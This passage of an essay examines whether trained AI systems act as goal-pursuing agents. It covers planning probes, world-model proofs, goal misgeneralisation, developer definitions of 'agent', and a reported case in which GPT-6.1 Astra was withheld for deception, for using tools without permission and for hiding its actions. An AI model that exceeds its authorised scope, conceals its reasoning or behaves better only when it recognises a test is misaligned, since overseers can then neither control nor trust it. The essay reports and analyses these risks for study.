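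Which of these is relevant depends on what people want to know. If the question is what a released copy will do this afternoon, they should look at how that copy responds to change. They should also consider the training process if the question is what the product will be like in a year, since training will keep adjusting it to whatever the company rewards. If the company retrains every night on the day's conversations, the two questions become nearly the same. The product could steadily get better at keeping users online, even though anyone who inspected a single copy would find only fixed reactions.

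Training can also build the adjustment into the product, as evolution did when it produced animals with brains.

### Planning inside a network that has no planner

Many systems trained by reinforcement learning are "model-free", meaning that their developers gave them no explicit model of how the world responds to actions. A developer who read such a system's code would find no planning program and might reasonably call the system reactive. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that description fits a network that plays Sokoban.

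In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in the wrong corner may make the puzzle impossible. The network had three layers and ran three rounds of calculation before each move. Earlier researchers had noticed that networks of this design did better when given extra time to calculate, as one would expect of a planner. But a large collection of learned rules of thumb might have the same effect.

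Bush and colleagues required three things of a planner. It must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained simple probes to read two facts about each square from the network's internal state:

- whether the player would step onto the square later, and from which direction
- whether the player would push a box off the square, and in which direction

The probes did far better than probes that could see only the board, so the information was probably in the network and not just in the probes. Drawn as arrows, the probes' predictions formed connected routes between boxes and targets, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some puzzles, the network began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The researchers also made the network wait five moves before acting in 1,000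 puzzles, and overall the predictions became more accurate as it waited.

To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers changed them. They built puzzles with a short and a long solution, then altered the network's internal state to represent the long one. For comparison, they made random changes of about the same size. The table gives the percentage of 200 puzzles of each type in which the network followed the long solution, with the result for random changes in brackets.

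| Route the researchers changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's own path | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| The path of a box | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

This is strong evidence that the internal routes guide what the network does. Arghal and colleagues' probes of a language model could show only that such information was present. Bush and colleagues also found that the plans became readable at about the point in training when the network began to benefit from extra time.

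The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which the network replaced a bad route with a better one. The network's design also suits the task unusually well, since each position in its memory corresponds to a square on the board. The researchers found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary network in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

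Telling agents from non-agents by reading code is difficult even in a case that seems clear. Orseau and colleagues described AlphaGo's policy network as playing well without looking ahead, and its program contains no search. But Bush and colleagues cite evidence of look-ahead inside a network that plays chess, so the absence of a search program does not show that a network isn't looking ahead.

### What competence at many goals requires

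The Sokoban result concerns what one network happened to learn, so it doesn't show whether every system that steers the world effectively must contain a model of it. Some kinds of steering don't require one. A commenter on *clarifying the agent like structure problem* points out that a black hole draws distant matter into a tiny region without containing any model or plan.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that competence at many different goals does require one. They define a world model as a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. They assume that:

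- the environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and its rules never change
- the agent can see the whole state, has at least two possible actions and does not act at random
- someone can give the agent goals made of several subgoals in a row, or a choice between such sequences
- for every goal with up to *n* subgoals in a row, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance

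The proof uses the agent's choices as measurements. Suppose a robot can open a stiff door with probability 0.7 on each attempt. A tester lets it choose between two goals, succeeding at most *k* times in ten attempts or succeeding more than *k* times, and its first action shows which it has chosen. With *k* = 6, the chance of at most six successes is 35%, so a capable robot chooses "more than six". With *k* = 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it chooses "at most seven". From this switch, the tester can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time. The robot could not have chosen well without some information about the door, although it may never have calculated a probability.

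If the true probability is P and the tester's estimate is P̂, the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, this limit is 0.22 for goals of up to 11 subgoals, 0.07 for 101 and 0.02 for 1,001. Agents that can carry out longer tasks must therefore contain more accurate information about the world. An agent that pursues only immediate results needs none of this information. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance at goals decided on the next step reveals nothing useful about these probabilities.

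They also tried a version of the method on a simulated agent in a world with 20 states and five actions. The agent broke the assumptions by failing completely at some goals, but they still recovered the world's rules with a low average error as long as the agent did well on average.

Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy contains a world model, but they say explicitly that they do not prove the agent uses it, so the theorem does not show that the agent plans. A table that listed the best action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem, because a tester could extract the probabilities from it, but the table would only look up responses. So a system can contain all the information a planner would need and still be reactive in the sense that matters here. Such a table would probably be impossibly large, which is a practical reason to expect capable systems to compute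 their choices in a more compact way.

Two papers from 2026 revise the result in different ways. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that sometimes act at random, provided that δ is below one half. An agent therefore can't avoid learning about its environment by acting at random, although the tester's estimates become less accurate. The paper also shows that the agent can be less general than the original theorem required, because goals that combine only two sequences are enough.

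Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent is equally reliable at everything. They prove that if an imperfect agent acts only on the current state and its goal, its failure rate will reach any given level short of total failure on some sufficiently long goal. This weakens the original theorem less than it may seem to, because Richens and colleagues' proof requires the agent to be reliable only on a small set of goals up to a fixed length. But it suggests that real systems model some parts of their environment well and others badly.

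Lu and colleagues therefore test one step at a time. A shopping agent, for example, might understand the rest of a website well but fail because it can't log in. If an agent performs well on goals that depend only on a particular step, they can put an upper limit on the error in its knowledge of that step. For P = 0.7, goals of up to ten subgoals and a failure rate of 5%, their limit is about 0.06, compared with 0.22 from the original formula. In the basic version of their procedure, however, the tester must already know the true probability to certify the agent's knowledge of it.

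### How wide the gap is

A wide range of behaviour lies between reacting and maximising. The table places five systems in that range according to what guides their next action and how they respond to change.

| System | What guides its next action | What happens when circumstances change |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | A comparison of the last few seconds | The individual keeps its rule, and selection may change its descendants |
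| Digger wasp | A routine, adjusted by inspection and memory | Some individuals find a new method after a few failures |
| Sokoban network | Internal routes that it revises before moving | It replans when walls appear or disappear |
| Agent that is reliable at many long goals | A policy that contains a world model, whether or not it plans | It handles new goals, but perhaps not new rules |
| Ideal expected utility maximiser | The probability-weighted value of every option | It always chooses the best option, given its beliefs |

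These systems have different abilities and can't be ranked on a single scale. The Sokoban network plans several moves ahead, but it does only one kind of task, and its developers had to train it on 250 million moves. A wasp may not plan at all, but after six failures she can work out how to hold a caterpillar on a slope. The giant lookup table would outperform both without comparing any outcomes. Drexler is therefore right that no clear line separates maximising from reacting, and a developer who asks only whether a product maximises or reacts will usually get a misleading answer.

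It is easier to answer the narrower question of whether a system predicts the results of possible actions in a way that affects what it does. The bacterium does not, and the Sokoban network very probably does. The answer can still be partial, because a system may predict some parts of its environment much better than others. Asking whether a system has a world model would help less. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for anything from video generators to models that predict observations and actions together, and that the boundaries between predicting the world, simulating it and acting in it have become blurred.

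Answering the narrower question requires experiments. Researchers could apply the method of Bush and colleagues to a chatbot's representation of the user's likely reaction. If changing that representation changed the reply to match, the chatbot would be choosing its words partly for their effect, even if its developers meant only to train it to answer.

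## Whether developers know the goals of what they train

A developer can show by experiment that a product plans ahead and still not know what goal its plans serve. McCluskey's criterion sorts systems by how broad their goals are, so applying it requires knowing those goals. A developer can read the goal of a hand-written route planner in its code. Developers of a trained network know which goal they were trying to produce, but the network may have learned a different one.

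### What developers choose and what they must infer

Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to train a coding agent to repair faults. Its developers know several things for certain, because they chose them:

- **The training objective.** They wrote the rule that scores each attempt, such as one point if every test passes.
- **The episode length.** An episode is one attempt, from receiving the task to receiving the score. They know how many steps it can last, and that nothing after the end affects the score.
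- **The memory.** They decide what the agent can carry over from one task to the next.
- **The tools and permissions.** They decide which files it can open, which programs it can run and which accounts it can use.

Developers have to infer what a trained network pursues. A network trained to repair faults in code might aim to repair the fault, to make the tests pass, or to please whoever is scoring it. If only a real repair passes the tests, all three aims earn the same score, so developers can't tell from the training scores which one the network has. A network with an unrelated long-term aim could also earn full marks if it behaved well during training in order to pursue that aim later.

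A system's goals may extend further ahead than the episodes it was trained on. A network trained on one-hour tasks gets no reward for anything that happens next week, so training doesn't directly encourage goals that extend that far. But it doesn't necessarily limit the network's goals to the hour either. A delivery robot trained on one-hour shifts might learn the goal of getting parcels delivered, rather than the goal of getting them delivered within the current shift. The two goals lead to the same behaviour until the robot gets a chance to do something during one shift that helps the next.

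### A coin at the end of the level

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed that the goal a network learns can differ from the one its developers intended. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained a network on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it on levels where the coin was elsewhere. The character still avoided obstacles skilfully, but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

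*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) credits this work with introducing the term "goal misgeneralisation". *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that Langosco and colleagues distinguished it from a loss of competence. A character that fell into the first pit on a new level would have lost some of its ability, whereas the one that ran past the coin kept its ability and used it for something its developers hadn't intended.

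The goals "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned identical scores on every training level, so even a perfect score gave the developers no evidence about which one the network had learned. Moving the coin in as few as 2% of the training levels made the character much less likely to miss it. But developers can only make this change if they have thought of the difference between the coin and the end of the level, and a general-purpose system has far more such differences than a video game.

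A program can search for some of them automatically. The minimax regret method chooses training situations in which a system does much worse than it could have done:

regret = best possible score − actual score

A character that always runs right scores 1 on an ordinary level, where the best possible score is also 1, so its regret is 0. If the coin is in a side passage, the character scores 0 when it could have scored 1, so its regret is 1 and the method will produce more levels like that. Choosing the levels with the lowest scores can fail, because every character scores low on some levels. The method reduces goal misgeneralisation, but it still needs developers to supply a correct score for each new situation, which is easy for a coin but not for a five-year software project.

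### Opposite behaviour on identical questions

Language models can show a similar gap even when the task doesn't change. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model to get worse at some questions as it got better at others. They started with Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, and a set of multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared once labeled "Distribution: A" and once labeled "Distribution: B".

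They invented two characters for the model to imitate. Alice answers correctly when the label is A and refuses when it is B, while Bob does the opposite. The researchers wrote each character's responses to 375 questions under both labels, for 1,500 examples in total. After training on these, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

Next they used reinforcement learning on 480 questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model learned to answer as Alice every time, although nobody rewarded it for using her name. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original Gemma's 65.1%. On the same questions labelled B, it fell from 40% to zero. Training on B instead had the reverse effect.

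The explanation is that training changed how often each character appeared. The model's average reward on questions labelled A is

J = w_Alice × r_Alice + w_Bob × r_Bob

where w is how often the model answers as that character and r is the character's accuracy. If Alice is right 60% of the time and Bob always refuses, an even mixture scores 0.30. Answering as Alice every time raises this to 0.60, which matches a preliminary run in which the model sampled its answers at random. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of this set-up, training makes every character with a lower reward disappear. Behaviour on questions labelled B isn't part of the formula, so training does nothing to preserve it.

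In another version, the questions had year labels. Training on questions labelled 2025 improved the model's answers for that year but not for 2026 or 2027, and further training on 2026 didn't improve its answers for 2027. If a company retrained such a model after each failure, the model would still fail on the next year's questions.

The basic result also held for three other models, including a version of Gemma 27 times as large. The experiment shows that a model can do well on its training tasks and do the opposite elsewhere, even when it has the ability to do well there. This matters more for the most capable models, because extensive evidence shows that they can often distinguish a test from real use. The researchers built all the models in the experiment to fail, so it doesn't show how often commercial models have hidden conditions like these.

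### When the intended bounds did not hold

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to the company's *Safety overview* (2026), the model stayed within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

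Six days later, OpenAI updated the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's safety tests, to caution that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. OpenAI had also found that the new model could control its written reasoning better than its predecessor and was less likely to include incriminating information there. Reading this reasoning is one of the main ways developers try to infer what a model is pursuing, so although the model's behaviour had improved, developers had less evidence about why.

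On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) attributes the decision to high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model used outside tools and services without permission and tried to hide what it had or hadn't done. The model was worse than its predecessor at both staying in scope and reporting its actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

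OpenAI had intended the model to stay within its tasks, but training had not produced a model that reliably did so. The public accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour fit three explanations. It may have cared only about finishing the task and used whatever means were available, it may have misunderstood what it had permission to do, or it may have been pursuing something beyond the task. Only the last involves a broad goal in McCluskey's sense, so the accounts don't show that the model had one.

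His criterion therefore leaves out part of the danger. Minsky's remark about turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery already implied that a system can pursue a narrow goal by far-reaching means. A developer who correctly classified GPT-6.1 Astra's goals as narrow would still have had good reason to withhold it from customers.

The episode also partly supports McCluskey's confidence in developers, since OpenAI's researchers found the problem before release. They could judge the model's behaviour without settling what its goals were. But such a judgement may not stay valid for long. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical review, says that developers can do most of the training that separates GPT-6.1 from GPT-6 within about a week. It also argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI presents as better alignment may be a warning sign. For example,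 a model might behave better in tests because it had become better at recognising them.

### The network, the scaffold or the product

How much developers can know about a system also depends on where they draw its boundary. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was due to appear in both ChatGPT and Codex. Its predecessor also runs "dots", which OpenAI describes as "always-on agents built to handle everything". The same network can therefore be part of a chatbot, a coding agent and a permanent assistant.

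| Object | What developers can know | What they must infer or predict |
|---|---|---|
| The network alone | Its training data, objective and episodes | What it tends to do in situations unlike its training |
| The network with its scaffold | Its instructions, tools, memory and loop | Whether it keeps to the instructions and what it uses the memory for |
| The deployed product | Its permissions, its monitoring and who can stop it | What customers will ask it to do and which accounts they will connect |

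Rules about agents should apply to the deployed product, with its tools and permissions. But a tendency to exceed instructions probably comes from the network and could appear in every product that uses it. So besides classifying the product, developers need to test the network in many different scaffolds, including ones that give it more freedom than any current product does.

Developers also need to know which limits work only if the network follows them, such as an instruction to work in one folder. Withholding the password to the other folders should work whatever the network's goals are, so a developer who relies on that kind of limit needs to know less about those goals.

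Even security barriers become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI judges that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. A barrier that a model can get past works only as long as the model doesn't try. OpenAI responded by isolating the model more strictly and monitoring it whenever it uses tools. These precautions make sense for a developer who can't be sure what goals a model is pursuing.

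### Whether agency is a thin layer

Developers would have an easier job if a model's intelligence and its goals were in separate parts. In 2022 the commenter ESRogs argued that "the smart part is not the agent-y part". On this view, a model becomes intelligent by learning to predict and compress huge amounts of data, and agency is a simple addition, rather like a prompt, so people could use the intelligent part without the addition. McCluskey, on his blog Bayesian Investor, thought this was mostly correct, at least in Drexler's sense of agency.

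ESRogs also argued that a system's intelligence does not determine which part of the world its goals concern. AlphaGo could become far better at Go and still have no goal about whether its computer stays plugged in, since being unplugged isn't an event in the game. But ESRogs added that developers train a program on games that run on particular hardware, so the goal it learns could concern the recorded result instead of the game itself.

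The computer scientist Boaz Barak made a similar argument about language models in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023). An ordinary person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion strongwoman, because the forklift supplies the strength while the driver decides what to lift. A network trained to predict the next piece of text could likewise supply intelligence to a person or an AI agent without being an agent itself. Barak estimated that training on prediction took 99.9% of the computing power used to train a model such as GPT-3.5, and that only a light "adapter" turned it into a chatbot.

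He expected this to continue because training a large model takes trillions of small adjustments, and a system can't make that many if it has to act in the world and wait for a reward each time. He accepted that companies would build agents, but thought many of those agents would share one predictor. He therefore thought many competing agents were more likely than a single dominant one.

The estimate of 99.9% is now out of date. In July 2025 the AI company xAI said it had used reinforcement learning (RL) "at pretraining scale" for Grok 4, which implies roughly as much computing power as the earlier training on prediction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* refers to a "large frontier RL run" that the company restarted on 28 August 2026, after pausing it to introduce new safety requirements. Developers avoided much of the delay that Barak described by using tasks that a computer can score automatically,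 such as mathematics problems and programs with tests, and they can run many attempts at once.

Reinforcement learning also seems to make models more intelligent. OpenAI states that this training teaches its models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. One critic of ESRogs had predicted something very similar, arguing that to invent useful new concepts, an AI would need to choose what to think about, much as a player chooses moves in a game. It would have to set itself smaller goals, reread a textbook because it expected to learn something, and notice which kinds of thought were productive. If so, part of what makes an AI smart is agent-like, and removing its agency would also remove some of its intelligence.

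The experiment with Alice and Bob gives the thin-layer view some support. Reinforcement learning restored Gemma to roughly its original accuracy, so the ability to answer came from its earlier training. But training on 480 questions was enough to determine whether the model used that ability or refused. A layer that takes little training can still control the behavior that developers care about. Developers would need to know what the layer does, and they can't learn that from the amount of computing power used to train it.

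### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues want to build a capable system without that layer. In their 2025 paper on the risks of superintelligent agents, they base agency on three things: intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances, which are the actions available to a system. A system that lacked either of the last two would not be much of an agent, however intelligent it was. They propose a system called Scientist AI, which would keep the intelligence and remove as much of the other two as possible.

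It would have two main parts. One would produce theories that might explain a set of observations, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Each answer would be a probability averaged over the theories, with each theory weighted by how well the evidence supports it.

Suppose a laboratory asks whether an experiment will cause a dangerous leak. A theory with a 95% probability of being true puts the risk at 0.1%, and a rival theory with a 5% probability puts it at 40%. The combined risk is

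0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.4 ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1%. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would underestimate the danger by a factor of about 20. Bengio and colleagues suggest using such estimates as a guardrail for ordinary AI agents, by blocking any action whose estimated risk of harm exceeds a limit set by people.

The training should discourage agency in several ways. The system learns to explain observations, and it gets no reward for what people do with its answers. Each question has only one correct probability given the evidence and the system's starting assumptions, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effects. It would also treat human writing as evidence that somebody made a statement, without assuming the statement is true. This should make it less likely to adopt the aims of the people it reads about than a model that learns to imitate them.

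The argument from a single correct answer applies fully only to perfect training. The CoinRun network, for example, learned to play its training levels well but still went wrong elsewhere. A Scientist AI will never see every possible question in training, and nobody can guarantee what will shape its mistakes on the rest. The critic's point about choosing what to think about also applies, because finding good theories might require a system to set goals for itself.

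A prediction can also come true because people believe it, like the one that drove a patient to despair. Developers could ask what would happen if nobody saw the prediction, but the answer would be less useful to anyone who plans to publish it.

People could also turn the system into an agent very easily by using it as the predictor in a loop that maximises V(P(s, a)). So its safety would depend on who could use it and what they could connect it to, even if the system was clearly not an agent on its own.

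The 2025 paper set out a research plan, not a finished system. In June of that year, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit with about $30 million in funding, to carry out the plan. Convincing evidence would be a system that matches commercial models on difficult scientific questions and shows no sign of choosing its answers for their effects. Researchers could test how it chooses its answers with the method used on the Sokoban network, as they could for a chatbot.

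### Whether the warning sign has appeared

McCluskey thought that if competing required broad utility functions, that would be a warning sign of both high risk and a flaw in the services model. In 2019 he could not think of a realistic case in which waiting for human approval would create a strong incentive to use an agent instead. A reader of his review suggested high-speed share trading, and thought that trading programs might have contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices suddenly collapsed and quickly recovered.

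By 2022 McCluskey was more worried about this pressure. He wrote that the cost of human monitoring would tempt people to make superhuman systems "more agenty", and he would not bet on services under human control staying competitive. He expected services to reach human level between a few months and a decade before general AI became broadly agent-like, given mildly optimistic assumptions about how responsible the leading developers would be. He added that companies, governments, trade unions and universities have limited goals, but that these goals often become broad enough to do more harm than one would expect from a mere tool.

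The competitive pressure he described is now visible. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes the model as bringing agents closer to doing complex professional work on their own. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI. GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to need even less human help. An always-on assistant also resembles the larger version of McCluskey's pizza company, whose owner delegated because he could no longer supervise every decision.

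But companies can sell systems that handle a broad range of tasks without giving them broad goals. An assistant that books a flight on Monday and files a tax return on Tuesday may have no goal beyond completing each request. Drexler always intended his services to cover every kind of task between them. The move to longer assignments with less supervision is better evidence for McCluskey's warning, because an assistant with a standing responsibility has to decide for itself what needs doing and when. Still, it doesn't show that developers have had to build systems that pursue one broad aim for years.

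The sign was also easier to recognise in the kind of software McCluskey had in mind, because a developer who writes a utility function knows whether it is broad. Nobody writes a utility function for a language model, so training could broaden its goals without anyone deciding to broaden them. Developers would then have to notice the change in the model's behaviour. One practical warning sign would be a rise, from one model to the next, in how often models exceed their authorised scope. OpenAI already tests for this, and its results got worse between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra.

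## Whether developers agree in practice

McCluskey predicted that developers would be able to agree on which systems are agents, at least in the cases that matter. In 2019, there were few commercial products to test this on. Since then, companies have published definitions, researchers have sorted products using explicit criteria, and lawmakers have started to draft their own definitions.

### The definitions companies use

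In 2024 Anthropic described agents as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The same year LangChain, which makes software for building agents, defined an agent as a system that uses a language model to decide an application's control flow (the order in which its steps run). *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) quotes both as evidence that companies use the word inconsistently.

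Anthropic has largely kept its wording. Its *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use to accomplish a task, rather than following a fixed script. The model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs to consult a person. For example, someone might ask Anthropic's Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. If the expense system flagged a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit, Claude might ask whether to look up the company's expense policy before trying again.

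OpenAI's definitions describe agents as systems that work with little supervision, and mention neither tools nor repetition. In 2023 Shavit and colleagues defined agentic systems as those that can pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that agents "can do work for you independently", and a press pack that October used nearly the same words.

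The table applies these definitions to three systems. In the middle one, a language model reads a customer's email and picks one of two replies that a programmer wrote. The verdicts are inferences from the definitions' wording.

| Definition | Translation service | Email sorter | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: the model directs its own processes and tool use | No | No | Yes |
| LangChain: the model decides the control flow | No | Yes | Yes |
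| OpenAI (2025): the system does work for the user independently | Arguably yes | Arguably yes | Yes |

All three definitions classify the coding agent as an agent. But read literally, OpenAI's also covers a translation system, Drexler's standard example of a service, because it takes a task and completes it without help.

### Tools in a loop

The programmer Simon Willison spent years collecting definitions of "agent" because he found the word too vague to use. He gathered 211 on Twitter and had Google's Gemini model sort them into 13 groups. In September 2025, he settled on one in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The large language model (LLM) calls a tool, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to select its next step. The loop ends when it meets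 a stopping condition. Willison considered requiring that a user set the goal, but decided against it because in some products one model sets goals for another.

Other developers were already using similar language. An Anthropic speaker told a developer conference in May 2025 that agents are "models using tools in a loop", according to Willison's *19 posts tagged "agent-definitions"*. That month, the French company Mistral published a longer definition that described agents as autonomous systems that plan and take actions. Willison thought the two definitions meant the same thing.

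This is the best evidence so far for McCluskey's prediction. The definition is short, developers at several companies use it or something close to it, and one developer can check another's classification by reading the code. However, the claim that the field has settled on it is the impression of one well-informed person, Willison, who limited it to people who build software with language models. He still expected business executives to use "agent" to mean a replacement for human staff.

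Experts continued to differ. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said people should think of an agent as like an employee or intern, and estimated it would take about a decade to fix the shortcomings of existing agents, such as their inability to keep learning. Willison thought coding agents that ran tools in a loop had already arrived, but he agreed with Karpathy that no system that could replace a human employee would appear in 2025, so much of their apparent disagreement was about what "agent" means.

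Bent proposes a stricter test with three minimum requirements. An agent must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment. It must pursue goals through several planned steps, adapting them to circumstances. It must also keep an up-to-date representation of its environment that persists between interactions. In Bent's view, a standard robot vacuum cleaner passes, although it falls outside Willison's definition because it contains no language model.

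The two approaches also differ over language models with tools, which Willison treats as the central case and Bent calls a "significant edge case". Bent says that their classification depends on how developers connect the tools and what the system then does, and that two systems with similar high-level designs can fall on different sides of the threshold. Finding the loop is enough to classify a system under Willison's approach, but a developer who follows Bent has to investigate further.

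Developers may also disagree about how many agents they have. In May 2026 Willison quoted the technologist Boris Mann, who called the phrase "11 AI agents" meaningless and compared it to having 11 spreadsheets or browser tabs open. The number would matter to an inspector applying a rule to each agent separately, though it matters little to most users.

### Sorting real products

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) describes the first edition of a public database of the same name, which covers 67 systems available by the end of 2024. The editors declined to define "agent". They looked for a significant combination of the four properties that Chan and colleagues had listed, such as directness of impact and long-term planning, and used a flow chart to decide whether to include each system. The last step let them include a system at their own discretion, which they did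 only for systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released, such as OpenAI's o3.

Their exclusions show where they found the boundary difficult:

- They left out products that were not meaningfully more agentic than ChatGPT-4o, including IBM's WatsonX and several assistants for businesses.
- They left out tools that only propose fixes for reported faults in code, because such tools cannot carry out a wide range of open-ended tasks.
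- They left out development frameworks without a qualifying flagship system. These included AutoGPT, although it was one of the first widely known programs to run a language model in a loop.

Casper and colleagues warn readers not to infer from the existence of an index that the field can be neatly classified.

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, used more precise criteria for the second edition. A system had to meet all four of these:

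- **Autonomy.** It can do most of a task independently, though it may rely on a person for critical decisions.
- **Goal complexity.** It can take a high-level instruction and reliably make at least three tool calls on its own.
- **Interaction with its environment.** It can choose its tools and has write access to a computer, so it can change things as well as read them.
- **Generality.** It can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

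The 2025 AI Agent Index started with 95 candidates and kept 30. Some of the other 65 may still be agents, because a product also had to be publicly available, usable without software engineering skills, and prominent enough by measures such as search traffic or the developer's valuation. The index also excluded products that work only in one field. It included Claude Code, which can do general tasks by writing code, but left out GitHub Copilot, which it classed as a coding-only tool.

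The first edition of the index used ChatGPT as its example of a system with too little agency, and the second included it among the 30 agents. OpenAI had added agentic features in the meantime, so a good criterion should have produced a different classification. IBM's watsonx also moved from the excluded list to the index. That change is harder to interpret, because the editors had rewritten their criteria and may have assessed a different version of the product.

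The index is good evidence that a team can agree on a list if it writes down its rules and discusses the hard cases. It doesn't show that two teams would produce the same list. Staufer and colleagues found discrepancies in only 37 of the 1,350 pieces of information they recorded, or 2.7%, but these concerned facts such as a product's price or safety testing. They did not publish how often they initially disagreed about whether a product was an agent.

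### How often judges agree

No published study appears to have asked several developers to independently sort the same systems into agents and non-agents. The closest is *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025), in which three researchers scored ten applications by reading their code. All ten used AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. The researchers rated each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes, which measured its level of autonomy rather than whether it was an agent.

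Much of the scoring relied on settings in the code. For example, AutoGen has a setting that controls when the program consults a person. "Always" scores lower on autonomy, "terminate" scores in the middle, and "never" scores higher. Two other settings determine whether the program can run code it has written and whether it does so inside a container, a sealed-off environment that protects the rest of the computer.

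The raters' overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. The last column below gives the final scores they agreed on after comparing results.

| Attribute | Kappa | Applications rated lower / middle / higher |
|---|---|---|
| How the program coordinates its agents | 0.67 | 2 / 5 / 3 |
| When it consults a person | 0.65 | 2 / 1 / 7 |
| The environment it runs in | 0.60 | 1 / 2 / 7 |
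| How well people can observe it | 0.47 | 5 / 5 / 0 |
| What actions it can take | 0.30 | 0 / 2 / 8 |

The lowest figure is for actions, which seems to be a problem for any definition that depends on what a system can do. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers often add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, so the standard settings don't reveal everything a program can do.

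The low figure for actions is probably due in part to the sample, however. Kappa discounts agreement that would happen by chance, and chance agreement is high when nearly every system gets the same rating. If the raters used the levels in roughly the proportions of the final scores, two raters would agree about actions by chance 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A kappa of 0.30 would then mean they actually agreed about 78% of the time, compared with about 80% for coordination by the same calculation. The raters may therefore have agreed almost as often about actions as about coordination, but on a sample with too little variety to show whether they could tell the levels apart.

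Three researchers who share a scoring scheme are also likely to agree more than developers who each have their own idea of an agent. Every application in the study used the same framework, so it didn't include the hardest comparisons, such as a chatbot against a self-driving car.

People can classify software design consistently when the categories are clear. In *Beyond Free-Form Generation* (2026), two annotators used a shared codebook to record how 179 language-processing systems were built. Their records produced the same interface classification for 163 of the systems, or 91.1%. This suggests that developers could probably agree on whether a program contains a loop with tools, although the study did not examine agency. Impressions of agency may vary more. Timaite and Castelle cite an experiment in which some participants saw chatbots as agentic and others did not.

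Researchers could test McCluskey's prediction directly and fairly easily by giving developers from different companies the same descriptions and code for several dozen systems, many of them borderline. They could ask each developer which systems are agents, then let the developers discuss the systems and ask again. If the developers agreed only after someone supplied a definition, the study would have tested the definition more than their judgement.

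### Agreement about a different line

Developers are converging on a definition of "agent" based on how a system is built, whereas Drexler and McCluskey worried mainly about how broad its goals are. A system can count as an agent by one of these criteria but not the other.

A coding agent might repair faults in only one program, deleting its working notes and stopping after each repair. Willison would call it an agent because it runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. It performs a service under Drexler's definition because its task, time and resources are all limited. Its goal is narrow by McCluskey's criterion, assuming that training produced the goal its developers intended.

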